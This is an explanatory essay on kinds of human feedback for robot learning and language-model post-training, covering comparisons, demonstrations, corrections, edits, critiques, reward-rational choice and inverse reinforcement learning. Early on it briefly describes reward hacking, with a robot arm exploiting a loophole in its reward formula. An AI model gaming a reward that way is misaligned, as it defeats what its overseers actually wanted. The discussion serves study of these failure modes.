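# Feedback beyond pairwise comparison in robot learning and language model post-training

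## What kinds of feedback are there besides choosing between two?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a formula for success written by an engineer. In one familiar version, a chat assistant shows two answers to the same request and asks which is better. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), researchers in the 2000s were already training software agents on rewards given by a person watching them and on advice about which action to take. Two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011. The name RLHF appeared roughly ten years later, with the work on language models.

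Besides choosing between two options, a teacher can show the learner what to do, take over from it, push it, rewrite its work, score it, or explain in words what went wrong. Each of these is a feedback modality, a form in which a teacher's judgement reaches the learner. Choosing between two has become so common that many writers treat it as the whole of RLHF. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) want to change that in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Robot researchers worked with several of the other kinds before language models were good enough to need them. Which kinds of feedback passed from one field to the other, which did not, and why?

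### Policies, trajectories and rewards

We use two examples throughout. In one, a robot arm carries a full mug across a desk, past an open laptop. In the other, a language model assistant drafts an email telling a customer that an order will arrive a week late.

The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines what the robot or language model does next. The arm's policy takes in camera images and joint positions (the state) and outputs a movement (the action). The assistant's policy takes in the request and the text so far and outputs the next token, which is a word or part of one. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, such as the mug's whole trip across the desk. For a language model, it is one response, or many turns if the model works through a longer task.

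A *reward* is a number for how good an action was in a given state. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory τ gives its return:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here s and a are the state and action at each of the H steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected return.

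It is hard to write a formula for the reward. If an engineer rewards the arm only for speed and for reaching the coaster, it will learn to swing the mug straight over the keyboard, because the formula has no term for the laptop. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term reward hacking for behaviour that gets a high score through a loophole like this one. For the email, there is no obvious formula at all. A *reward model*, which is trained on feedback to predict how good a behaviour is, can take the place of a formula. People judge a limited number of attempts, and the reward model extends their judgements to attempts that nobody has looked at.

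### How a model gets from pre-training to use

A language model starts with pre-training on a very large body of text. *Post-training* follows, and its classic form has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce target outputs, such as a good email that a person wrote in answer to the same request. Next, people compare answers from the fine-tuned model, and developers train a reward model on their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the fine-tuned model to score well on the reward model.

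In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) stresses that the comparisons should be between answers from the model being trained or a closely related model. Data from situations that the learner reached by its own actions is called *on-policy data*. A learner that has seen only its teacher's attempts will eventually reach situations its training did not cover, a gap called *covariate shift*.

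Developers now vary the sequence considerably. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the result of the check can serve as the reward.

Robots are trained in a similar sequence. Training usually starts with a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that is built on a pretrained vision-language model and turns images and instructions into movements. According to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, developers typically specialise it for a task by collecting hundreds of demonstrations in which an expert drives the robot by remote control. In the training step described in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the policy predicts a short run of movements from the latest images and the instruction, and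 is penalised for the distance between its prediction and what the expert did. This is supervised fine-tuning with movements in place of words. The other route is reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by interacting with its surroundings.

Classic language model training includes comparisons and a reward model. According to Bıyık, however, standard robot training ends with expert demonstrations, and the lighter forms of feedback that might follow once the robot is in someone's kitchen are still being researched.

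### What a comparison tells the learner

Suppose the arm makes the trip twice. On path A it carries the mug round the laptop, on path B over it, and the teacher picks A. Most systems turn choices like this into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that *Lecture 8*, from the lecture series accompanying Lambert's book, calls the backbone of reward modelling. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

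$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}$$

If path A has a return of 2 and path B a return of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal returns give 0.5. Training works backward from the recorded choices, adjusting the reward model to make them as probable as possible. If 100 people compare the two paths and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap between the returns is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Returns of 12 and 11 would fit just as well as 2 and 1, because the formula uses only the gap.

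Such a label leaves out a lot, including how much better A was. The teacher's click is the same whether path A avoided ruining a laptop or finished half a second sooner. A single choice can't determine the gap between the two scores, because a larger gap always makes that choice more probable. Estimating the gap takes many choices, some of which disagree. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* shows that under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer. That is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.045 when the gap is 3 and 95% of people agree. So a comparison on which everybody agrees, such as carrying coffee over the keyboard or well clear of it, is among the least useful for fitting the scores.

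The label also covers the whole trip. The teacher may have minded only the two seconds above the keyboard, but the formula only compares the sums for the two paths. The label doesn't include a reason either. If path A also happened to be slower, a reward model can learn to reward slowness, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that models trained on comparisons are prone to this kind of mistake because each label contains so little information. The teacher also can't say what would have been better than the chosen option. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown. For example, both drafts of the email might get the delivery date wrong.

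Researchers cause some of this loss themselves by discarding detail they have already collected. Lambert notes that early work on language models at Anthropic asked people to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but reduced the answers to a win or loss before training the reward model.

Still, comparisons became the default partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, for people and models alike. Kaufmann and colleagues add that comparisons suffer less than absolute ratings from bias and from people's inconsistent use of a scale. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, analysed a public dataset in which the same answers have comparisons, scores and written comments. Comparisons alone held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall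 preference, and the scores and comments added only a modest amount. But this test favours comparisons, because what it tried to recover was itself a preference. According to the survey, comparisons are enough to give the general direction, but not to find the step at which a chain of reasoning went wrong.

### The other kinds, by example

Metz and colleagues sort deliberate feedback by what the teacher is trying to do: instruct, evaluate or describe.

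The fullest kind of instruction is a *demonstration*, a complete example of the desired behaviour. The teacher steers the arm round the laptop by remote control, or writes the email from scratch. This shows the learner what would have been better, but it takes the teacher's time and helps only if the teacher has the skill to do the task well.

In an *intervention*, the teacher interrupts the learner partway through its attempt. If the arm heads for the laptop, the teacher might press the stop button, or take the controls, steer the arm away and hand control back. If the assistant is writing the email, the teacher might stop it mid-paragraph and type the next sentence, or stop it just before it sends. The timing of an intervention is informative, and Bıyık argues that the moments when the teacher could have stepped in but didn't are informative too.

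In a *physical correction*, the teacher pushes the robot arm away from an obstacle, such as a laptop, while the arm continues its task. The counterpart in text is an *edit*, in which a staff member changes a finished draft, for example by cutting a repeated apology and moving a new date to the top. An edit leaves both versions available to compare, but after a push the learner has to estimate where the arm would have gone without it.

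Among the evaluative kinds, a *rating* gives a number or label to a single attempt, such as two stars for the mug's trip or a thumbs-up for the draft. It doesn't need a second attempt, but one person may give two stars where another would give three. A *ranking* puts several attempts in order. Sorting five drafts from best to worst gives ten pairwise comparisons, and the teacher has to read the customer's complaint only once.

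Some feedback describes in words what makes an output good or bad. A *critique* states what is wrong or right with an output, such as "you carried the mug over the keyboard" or "the new date comes too late in the message". It can identify both the relevant part of the output and the reason, but the learner must first work out how to act on it. (In older work on reinforcement learning, "critique" often means a bare mark of good or bad.) A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted. A rubric for the email might give three points for stating the new date in the first two lines, one for a single apology and four for promising nothing the company cannot deliver. One for the mug might require that the arm never pass above the laptop or tilt the mug by more than ten degrees. The teacher can write a rubric before the learner makes any attempts, then apply it to every one.

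People also give feedback without meaning to. They wince when a robot carries a mug over a keyboard, or they send a language model's draft without changing a word.

### Form, source and scope

Feedback varies in its form, in whether a person or a model produces it, and in how much of the behavior or output it covers. Lists of feedback types often mix these properties by putting "AI feedback" next to ratings, critiques and demonstrations. AI feedback can take any form, since a model can pick a winner, give a score or write a critique. Similarly, "step-level feedback" specifies only the part being judged, and a step can receive a score or a comment. Researchers have proposed finer schemes (Metz and colleagues use nine dimensions), but these three properties account for most of the differences.

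*Form* is what the teacher hands over: a choice, a number, a sentence, an example of the behaviour.

*Source* is who or what produced the feedback, usually a person or a model. The choice matters because model feedback is easy to produce in bulk but can diverge from what people want. An automatic check can replace either, for instance a sensor that detects a spill or a script that looks for the delivery date in the email.

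*Scope* is how much of the behaviour a judgement covers. A teacher can give two stars to the mug's whole trip, to the one second it spent above the keyboard, or to one feature of the trip, such as the mug's distance from the laptop. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, judging a whole attempt gives the teacher context but leaves the learner to work out which step led to the rating, while judgements on single steps are much easier to learn from but tedious for a person to supply.

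Every kind of feedback has a form, a source and a scope. When an AI judge gives a thumbs-down to the third sentence of the email, the form is a rating, the source is a model, and the scope is one step. Separating these properties matters most when comparing two methods. If an experiment compares people's rankings of whole emails with a model's scores for each sentence, and the scores work better, the result can't show which property made the difference because all three changed at once.

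### Three senses of "transfer"

To say that a kind of feedback transferred from robots to language models can mean three things, and they come apart.

In the weakest sense, a form of feedback transfers between robot learning and language model post-training if both fields collect it. A company that logs every change its staff make to its AI assistant's emails has a record of corrections, much as a roboticist has a record of pushes to a robot's arm. In a stronger sense, the algorithm transfers too, meaning that both fields turn the feedback into a training signal by the same method. Only the data transfers if, for example, the company fine-tunes the assistant on the final emails, while the roboticist uses each push to infer a reward by asking what the teacher must care about to have moved the arm that way.

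The last sense of transfer concerns the role feedback plays in practice. Demonstrations transferred completely in both data and algorithm, because both fields use them for supervised fine-tuning. But in the classic language-model recipe they are only the first stage, followed by comparisons and reinforcement learning, while for many robots they provide most of the policy's training.

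## Can every kind be read as evidence about one reward?

A roboticist can infer a reward from a push only because the person could have pushed the arm somewhere else, or left it alone. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same reasoning to many other kinds of feedback. In their model, a person giving any kind of feedback chooses from a set of options and tends to pick one that leads to good behaviour by the robot. A learner that knows the options can infer the reward from the choice. Demonstrations, pushes and sentences are then all evidence about the same reward, so the learner can combine them.

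### Options and groundings

For each kind of feedback, the model needs an *option set*, which is everything the person could have done, and a *grounding function*, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. The grounding function is necessary because only behaviour has a reward. For example, it maps pressing a stop button to a trip that ends halfway across the desk, and that trip has a reward.

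| Kind of feedback | What the person could have done | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of two paths | That path |
| Demonstration | Perform any possible path | That path |
| Physical correction | Push the arm by any amount in any direction | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the button or do nothing | Pressing: the path so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the whole planned path |
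| Praise or blame | Say "good" or "bad" | "Good": what the robot did. "Bad": what the person expected it to do |
| Language | Give any instruction the robot can interpret | All the paths that fit the instruction, each equally likely |

Comparison is the only kind of feedback in which the person sees every option. For the other kinds, the researcher has to work out what the options were. For example, if someone stops a robot arm halfway across a desk, the learner compares the arm hovering there until time runs out with the arm carrying on, and infers that carrying on would have been worse.

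Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner relative to what they expected of it. So although praise and blame look like scores, "bad" means that the person expected something better. A nervous new user might praise a robot for a clumsy trip, then blame it for a similar trip a month later, when they expect more.

When feedback is given in language, what the person didn't say is also evidence about the reward. A robot that never moves has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stay put would have told it to. Linguists call this inference pragmatic reasoning, and the model allows for it because the option set includes the sentences that the person could have used and didn't.

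### How a choice becomes evidence

People don't always pick the best option, so the model gives each option a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta R(\psi(c')))}$$

Here C is the option set, c is the option the person chose, and ψ is the grounding function, so R(ψ(c)) is the return of the behaviour that c stands for. If an option stands for several trajectories, the formula uses their average return. β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. Economists and psychologists call this a Boltzmann model of choice. With two options and β = 1, it is the Bradley-Terry formula.

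The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each reward it considers possible, multiplies each one by the probability of the person's choice under that reward, and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$P(R \mid c) \propto P(c \mid R, C)\, P(R)$$

Suppose the arm can carry the mug on a wide path around the laptop, a near path that skims its edge, or a direct path over the keyboard. These paths have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 if the teacher cares about the laptop, and 0, 1 and 2 if the teacher cares about speed. The learner considers both hypotheses equally likely, and β is 1.

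The teacher compares the wide path with the near one and picks the wide one. A teacher who cares about the laptop would do this with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73, and one who cares about speed with probability 0.27. So the choice favours the laptop hypothesis by about 2.7 to 1, and the learner now gives it a probability of 73%.

If the teacher had instead demonstrated the wide path, with all three available, the probabilities would be e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.67, and e⁰/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.09. That favours the laptop hypothesis by about 7.4 to 1, giving it a probability of 88%. The demonstration is stronger evidence because the teacher also passed up the direct path, which a hurried person would want most. Choosing the wide path over the direct path in a comparison would also have favoured the laptop hypothesis by 7.4 to 1.

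In principle, the learner can combine feedback simply by multiplying odds. The first comparison and the demonstration together give about 20 to 1. This assumes that, once the reward is fixed, one piece of feedback doesn't affect the other. The assumption fails if the teacher also chooses which kind of feedback to give. Someone who presses stop when they could have nudged the arm suggests that no nudge would have been enough. Jeon and colleagues model the teacher as first choosing a kind of feedback, then giving it. In their simulations, modeling that first choice improved the inference when the simulated person chose sensibly, and misled the learner when the person chose at random.

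### When the option set is wrong

Now suppose the remote control has a safety limit that keeps the arm from passing over the laptop, so the teacher can perform only the wide and near paths. A demonstration of the wide path should then count as evidence of 2.7 to 1, but the learner doesn't know about the limit and still counts it as 7.4 to 1.

If the teacher does care about the laptop, the learner becomes sure of the truth too quickly. If the teacher cares about speed, the learner wrongly becomes sure that the teacher cares about the laptop. This teacher will show the near path 73% of the time and the wide path 27% of the time. The near path has a reward of 1 under both hypotheses, so the learner learns nothing from it. Each wide path favors the laptop hypothesis by 7.4 to 1, and the direct path, which would favor the speed hypothesis, never appears. After eleven demonstrations, about three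 of them wide, the learner will put the odds at roughly 400 to 1 that the teacher cares about the laptop, and further demonstrations will make it more certain.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives a supermarket example of this mistake. A shopper buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

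They also simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds containing lava, and varied how the robot's assumed option set differed from the real one. The median loss in performance was zero for each of the five types of error they defined, so a wrong option set often made no difference to what the robot did. Assuming too many options even helped slightly on average, provided the person could still perform the best one. This matches the example of the teacher who cares about the laptop.

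The worst type of error led to an average loss about nine times that of the next worst. It occurred when the person had only bad paths to choose from, but the robot assumed there were better ones and overlooked some of the bad ones. The demonstrated path could then be the worst in the robot's set, and the robot would conclude that the person preferred long paths through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large option set, because that makes this case rarer. Their advice is reasonable on average, but it wouldn't help the hurried teacher with the restricted remote control, because the assumed set is already too large there.

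Even for a stop button, researchers disagree about which options the person is choosing between. Jeon and colleagues assume two, pressing it or not. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume that the person chose among all the moments at which they could have pressed it. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, assume that a press becomes more likely as the robot's mistakes accumulate, and don't model it as a choice between options. A robot will therefore learn something different from the same press at the same moment under each model.

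Freedman and colleagues point out that if a person chooses something outside the set of options the robot assumed, this shows that the assumption is wrong, and the robot can fall back on safe behaviour. They also propose having the robot ask the person what the options were. These checks are only a partial remedy, and neither is sure to work in the peanut example, because the more expensive pack is among the options the robot assumed and the shopper doesn't know what they missed.

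### All the comparisons against one demonstration

In the mug example, one demonstration gave more information about the reward than the first comparison. But Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that comparisons can constrain a reward more tightly than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

Their result concerns linear rewards, which score a path by adding up its features, such as speed and distance from the laptop, each multiplied by a weight w. They assume a teacher who never makes mistakes, so β is infinite. Each piece of feedback then becomes one or more constraints of this form:

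$$w^\top (\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)) \geq 0$$

Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the feature totals of the preferred path and the rejected one. Each constraint rules out the weights that would rank the rejected path higher. The volume of the remaining region measures how uncertain the weights still are.

A demonstration implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point. A person could also make each of those judgements as a comparison, so the set of all possible comparisons contains everything that demonstrations can reveal, and more. For example, a comparison can show how the near and direct paths rank against each other, but a faultless teacher who cares about the laptop will only ever demonstrate the wide path.

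Corrections can rank two bad paths only if both start in the same place, because a correction alters a path already under way. Comparisons can also rank paths that start in different places, such as one from the left side of the desk and one from the right. This is the only advantage over corrections that the proof relies on, and it would disappear if every path started in the same place.

The result also assumes, as Larian and colleagues state, that the extra rankings reveal something new. This assumption would fail if the learner were considering only the laptop and speed hypotheses, because one faultless demonstration of the wide path would rule out speed and leave nothing for comparisons to add.

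A single demonstration can still be more informative than a single comparison. The result covers every possible comparison, but a real teacher will make only some of them. One comparison gives one constraint, while one demonstration gives a constraint at every step for each action the teacher could have taken and didn't. When Larian and colleagues drew feedback at random in a small grid world, demonstrations left the smallest region at every number of queries from one to twenty, and comparisons came close only at fifteen or more.

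For a language model, the starting point is the prompt. Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so ordinary preference data lacks the rankings across different starting points that give comparisons their advantage over corrections.

More feedback of any kind may also not solve the problem. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward undetermined. For example, if nobody ever sits at the desk, the arm's trips across it cannot show how far the arm should stay from people.

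### Trying the model on an email

What a learner can infer from an edited email draft depends on what else it assumes the editor could have written. On the narrowest reading, the only options were the original draft and the edited one, so the learner concludes only that the edited version is better. On the widest reading, the editor could have written any email, so the final text counts as a demonstration and everything still in it looks deliberate. If a member of staff moves the delivery date to the top but leaves a clumsy apology because the customer is waiting, a learner using the widest reading would infer that they chose the apology.

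*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the narrow reading works. Suppose an ideal assistant would write version B of an email four times as often as version A. Misra and colleagues assume that a user shown A is then four times as likely to change it to B as a user shown B is to change it to A. Under this assumption, pairs of original and edited drafts follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and drafts expected to need less editing have higher rewards.

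The assumption that edits reveal preferences is doubtful when one change takes more work than its reverse. Deleting a paragraph from an email takes a second, while writing one takes several minutes. People will therefore cut long drafts more often than they extend short ones, even if they would be equally happy with either, and the learner will infer that they like short emails.

Misra and colleagues tested reading user edits as demonstrations and as comparisons, with a language model playing the user. On a summarising task, the untrained model's drafts needed edits amounting to about 0.95 of their length. Fine-tuning on the edited texts as demonstrations reduced this to 0.54 when the simulated user had fixed every problem, but only to 0.93 when it had fixed some of them. Treating the partial edits as comparisons reduced it to 0.83, but treating the thorough edits that way raised it to 1.08.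 Reading edits as comparisons is therefore safer when users fix only some problems, but it isn't always the better way to train.

Critiques are harder to fit into the model. "The new date comes too late in the message" describes a fault, and there are many ways to fix it. If the learner grounds the critique like an instruction, it stands for all emails with the date near the top, with each equally likely. Most of those emails are bad for other reasons, such as rudeness to the customer, so their average reward is weak evidence about the critic's point. The learner could instead ground the critique in the same draft with only the date moved, which turns it into a comparison between two drafts. But someone has to write the second draft, and if they write it badly, the learner will compare the wrong things.

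We also don't know what else the critic could have said. A critic who mentions only the date may have liked the apology, overlooked it, or run out of patience. And some critiques, such as "We don't deliver on Sundays", correct a factual error rather than express a preference. The assistant should then change its beliefs about deliveries, but the update described above can change only its beliefs about the reward.

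### People and rewards that don't fit

Real people don't choose according to a Boltzmann formula, but Jeon and colleagues defend it as a way of assuming as little as possible. If the learner knows only how far a person falls short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that fits this fact without adding any other information. That is a good defence if people's mistakes are random, but not if they are all in the same direction.

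Ghosal and colleagues studied how much the choice of β matters. Much of the earlier work used a single value, often 1, for every kind of feedback, even though steering an arm by remote control is much harder than picking the better of two videos. In their simulations, overestimating people's rationality badly damaged the inferred reward, while underestimating it did less harm. The mug example shows why. If a teacher who cares about speed mistakenly demonstrates the wide path, the learner treats this as evidence for the wrong hypothesis, at odds of 7.4 to 1 when β is 1 and about 400 to 1 when β is 3. Setting β too low mainly leaves the learner unsure for longer.

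Their remedy is to estimate β separately for each kind of feedback, by first asking people to give feedback as if they wanted some known reward. In simulation, this helped even with some systematic biases, making it easier to learn from people who were short-sighted or who fixated on the most intense moments, though a learner with an exact model of the bias often did much better. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. In a study with only seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which they gave through a deliberately slippery control, but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The method also depends on people convincingly pretending to want something they don't.

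Another problem arises when the true reward isn't among the learner's hypotheses. For example, the teacher may take the wide path because the arm is noisy and a colleague is asleep next to the laptop. The learner considers only the laptop and speed, and its probabilities must add up to one, so it becomes confident that the teacher wants the arm kept away from the laptop. A richer set of possible rewards helps, but it takes more feedback to narrow down. The learner can also track its estimate of β. If people look erratic under every reward it considers, the right one may be missing from the set.

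There may also be more than one reward. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 people preferred path A. Under the formula, all 100 want the same thing and 27 chose by mistake. But those 27 may have wanted something different, perhaps because they were in a hurry. One person's wishes can also vary. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), the source of the tasks that Misra and colleagues adapted, the simulated user wants one style of email for a friend and another for a colleague. A single reward can cover both if it depends on the recipient. Disagreement between people is harder to handle, and Jeon and colleagues describe combining different people's preferences ethically as an open problem.

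### What language model training uses

Language model post-training uses only part of the reward-rational choice method. Fitting a reward model to comparisons is the case with two options and β fixed at 1. The full method would keep a probability for each possible reward, but developers normally keep only the best-fitting one, so the result doesn't show how uncertain the learner should be. Direct preference optimisation uses the same choice formula.

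Developers train on demonstrations directly. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require them to ask what else the writer could have written or what the writer cared about.

One reason is the amount of computation required. The sum in the choice formula runs over every option, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible emails of 100 tokens. The learner would also have to consider every possible reward.

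Baur and colleagues argue that reward-rational choice doesn't by itself provide a method that scales, so they propose an approximation in which a neural network predicts the reward of each action and the uncertainty of that prediction. Comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops each have a formula for the probability of the feedback under a given reward, and all four train the same network. The formulas for ratings and stops don't treat the feedback as a Boltzmann choice, so different kinds of feedback can be evidence about one reward even if they aren't all choices of the same sort. So far, they have tested this on simulated feedback in standard control tasks. They report that other researchers have scaled the method theirs builds on, which learns from demonstrations alone, to reward models for language.

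## What happened to demonstrations?

A learner can copy the teacher's actions in a demonstration, or it can infer what the teacher wanted and pursue that. Robot researchers developed both approaches. Language model developers adopted copying almost unchanged, but they usually learn rewards from comparisons rather than demonstrations.

### Copying the teacher

*Behavioural cloning* turns a demonstration into a long list of prediction exercises: given what the teacher saw at this moment, what did the teacher do? Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of ALVINN, a driving system from 1988 that learned to mimic human drivers. The loss that training tries to reduce is:

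$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

D is the set of recorded states and actions, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the teacher's action. An action with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11.

Applied to a request x and the tokens y of the answer, the same formula gives the loss for supervised fine-tuning:

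$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Inverse-RLignment* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning as behavioural cloning. Robot developers still use the same objective. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes training a vision-language-action model to maximise the log-probability of the demonstrated movements, given the camera images and an instruction.

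Robots do need one adjustment, because a token comes from a fixed list while a movement is a set of continuous numbers. The simplest robot version predicts a single movement and penalises its squared distance from the teacher's. If half the demonstrations take the mug round the left of the laptop and half round the right, the prediction with the smallest average penalty lies between the two, straight over the keyboard. A language model avoids this because it can give "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" a probability of one half each and then pick one. Xiaomi's model can do something similar with flow matching, starting from a random movement and refining it in five steps. Different starting points can lead left or right.

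In both fields, the cloning loss doesn't account for the consequences of mistakes. If the email model gives the writer's word "sorry" a probability of 0.1, that adds 2.3 to the loss. Giving the correct delivery date the same probability adds the same amount, though the customer would only mind a wrong date. Cloning also leaves the learner exposed to covariate shift.

### Inferring what the teacher wanted

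*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy on it. The reward can still apply in situations where copying the demonstrated actions no longer works. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, a policy cloned from a handful of trips may repeat the old curve and pass over the keyboard, but a reward for staying away from laptops would still favour the right path.

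In the maximum-entropy form, when each action has a predictable result, the probability of a demonstrated trajectory is:

$$P(\tau \mid R) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R(\tau'))$$

This is the Boltzmann choice formula with every possible trajectory as an option and β set to 1. The normalising sum Z is hard to compute for the same reason as the sum over possible emails. If the arm can choose among ten movements at each of 50 steps, Z has 10⁵⁰ terms.

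The learner doesn't need Z itself, only how it changes as the reward changes. If φ stands for the reward model's parameters, the direction that makes a demonstration τ_E more probable is:

$$\nabla_\phi \log P(\tau_E) = \nabla_\phi R_\phi(\tau_E) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P}\left[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(\tau)\right]$$

Each update therefore raises the reward of what the teacher did and lowers the reward of what the learner would do if it followed the current reward. Estimating the second term from samples requires a policy trained on that reward, so the classical method solves a full reinforcement learning problem before every update. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) identify this as an obstacle to using the method at scale.

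Later methods alternate small updates to the reward and the policy. In generative adversarial imitation learning (2016), a classifier is trained to distinguish the teacher's behaviour from the learner's. The learner is rewarded when the classifier labels the learner's behaviour as the teacher's.

Faster computation doesn't solve every problem with demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often demonstrate behavior that differs from what they want from a machine. Someone who carries a mug over their own keyboard may want a robot to go around the keyboard. A learner that treats demonstrations as near-optimal also has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator.

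### Why language model developers kept copying

Cloning is faster than adversarial training. Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind timed both on T5, a family of language models. For the largest, with 3 billion parameters, a cloning update took about 1.0 seconds. An adversarial update took 1.4 seconds, plus about 1.8 seconds to generate the text for the classifier to classify. Adversarial training was also unstable. It worked on T5 only when they started from a model already trained by cloning, and they found it very hard to stabilise on a newer model, PaLM2.

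Practising on its own attempts may also help a language model less than a robot. A robot that drifts towards the laptop can learn from such practice how to steer away, but a language model normally can't take back a token. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is why learning from the model's own outputs as well as the fixed dataset barely improved accuracy on school maths problems, though it made the answers more varied. This argument is weaker for models that reason at length before answering, because they can write that a step was wrong and try another.

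The biggest reason is probably that comparisons offered another way to learn a reward and are easier to provide than well-written answers. Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF and direct preference optimisation as forms of inverse reinforcement learning, since both infer an objective from human feedback. By that broad definition, inverse reinforcement learning did become standard for language models, using choices instead of demonstrations as evidence.

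Copying demonstrations and inferring a reward from them are also closely related in language models. *Beyond Imitation* shows that, under standard assumptions and with no discount on later tokens, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to inverse soft Q-learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. A model fine-tuned by copying therefore has an implied reward for every token, which developers can extract and use for reinforcement learning.

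### Getting more from the same demonstrations

Wulfmeier and colleagues used this connection to build a training method that adds a penalty to the cloning loss, tying each token's probability to the estimated value of what follows. Without the penalty, the method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It can also run on a fixed dataset, without generating text. On summarising, translation and school maths, it generally matched or beat cloning, with small gains in quality and larger ones in variety.

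They also tested whether the implied rewards tracked the quality of the outputs. On a summarising task, where quality was measured by word overlap with reference summaries, the rank correlation was 0.64 when training included some of the model's own text and −0.05 for a cloned model. On maths, the correlation was only 0.17 even with the better method. A cloned model's implied reward may therefore be of little use as it stands, and *Beyond Imitation* measures its rewards against a baseline before training on them.

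Inverse reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when a demonstration leaves out the reasoning. Suppose an expert's solution gives only the final answer, but the model has to write a long chain of reasoning first. To calculate the answer's probability, cloning would have to add up the probabilities of every chain that could lead to it, which is another sum that can't be computed.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this by having a critic judge only the answers. The same language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic compares that answer with the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns reward for picking correctly, and the policy earns reward when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both earn a smaller reward for a tie.

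They tested it on a puzzle that involves making 24 from four numbers, on a range of harder maths problems, and on poetry, with GPT-5 as the judge:

| Training | Number puzzle, 1.5 billion parameters | Maths, 7 billion | Poems judged better than the expert's, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Policy and critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
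| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not applicable |

Training the model to copy the experts' maths answers didn't improve it, but using the same answers to train a critic added 13 points. An answer checker still did better where one was available, so the method is most useful for tasks like poetry, which have no such checker. The method also depends on a store of past answers that stops the critic forgetting. On the maths problems with a smaller model, it scored 41.3% with the store and 35.4% without it, compared with 35.7% for supervised fine-tuning.

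Experts sometimes do write out their reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learned a reward from these written steps in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, at least one of their three versions of the reward gave better results than supervised fine-tuning. On school maths, one model scored 85.8% with a reward based on the end of each solution, 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning, and only 38.4% with a reward based on every token.

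Some of that improvement may come from the expert's final answers rather than the expert's reasoning. The method labels one of the model's own solutions as good if its final answer matches the expert's, which for maths problems is close to having an answer key.

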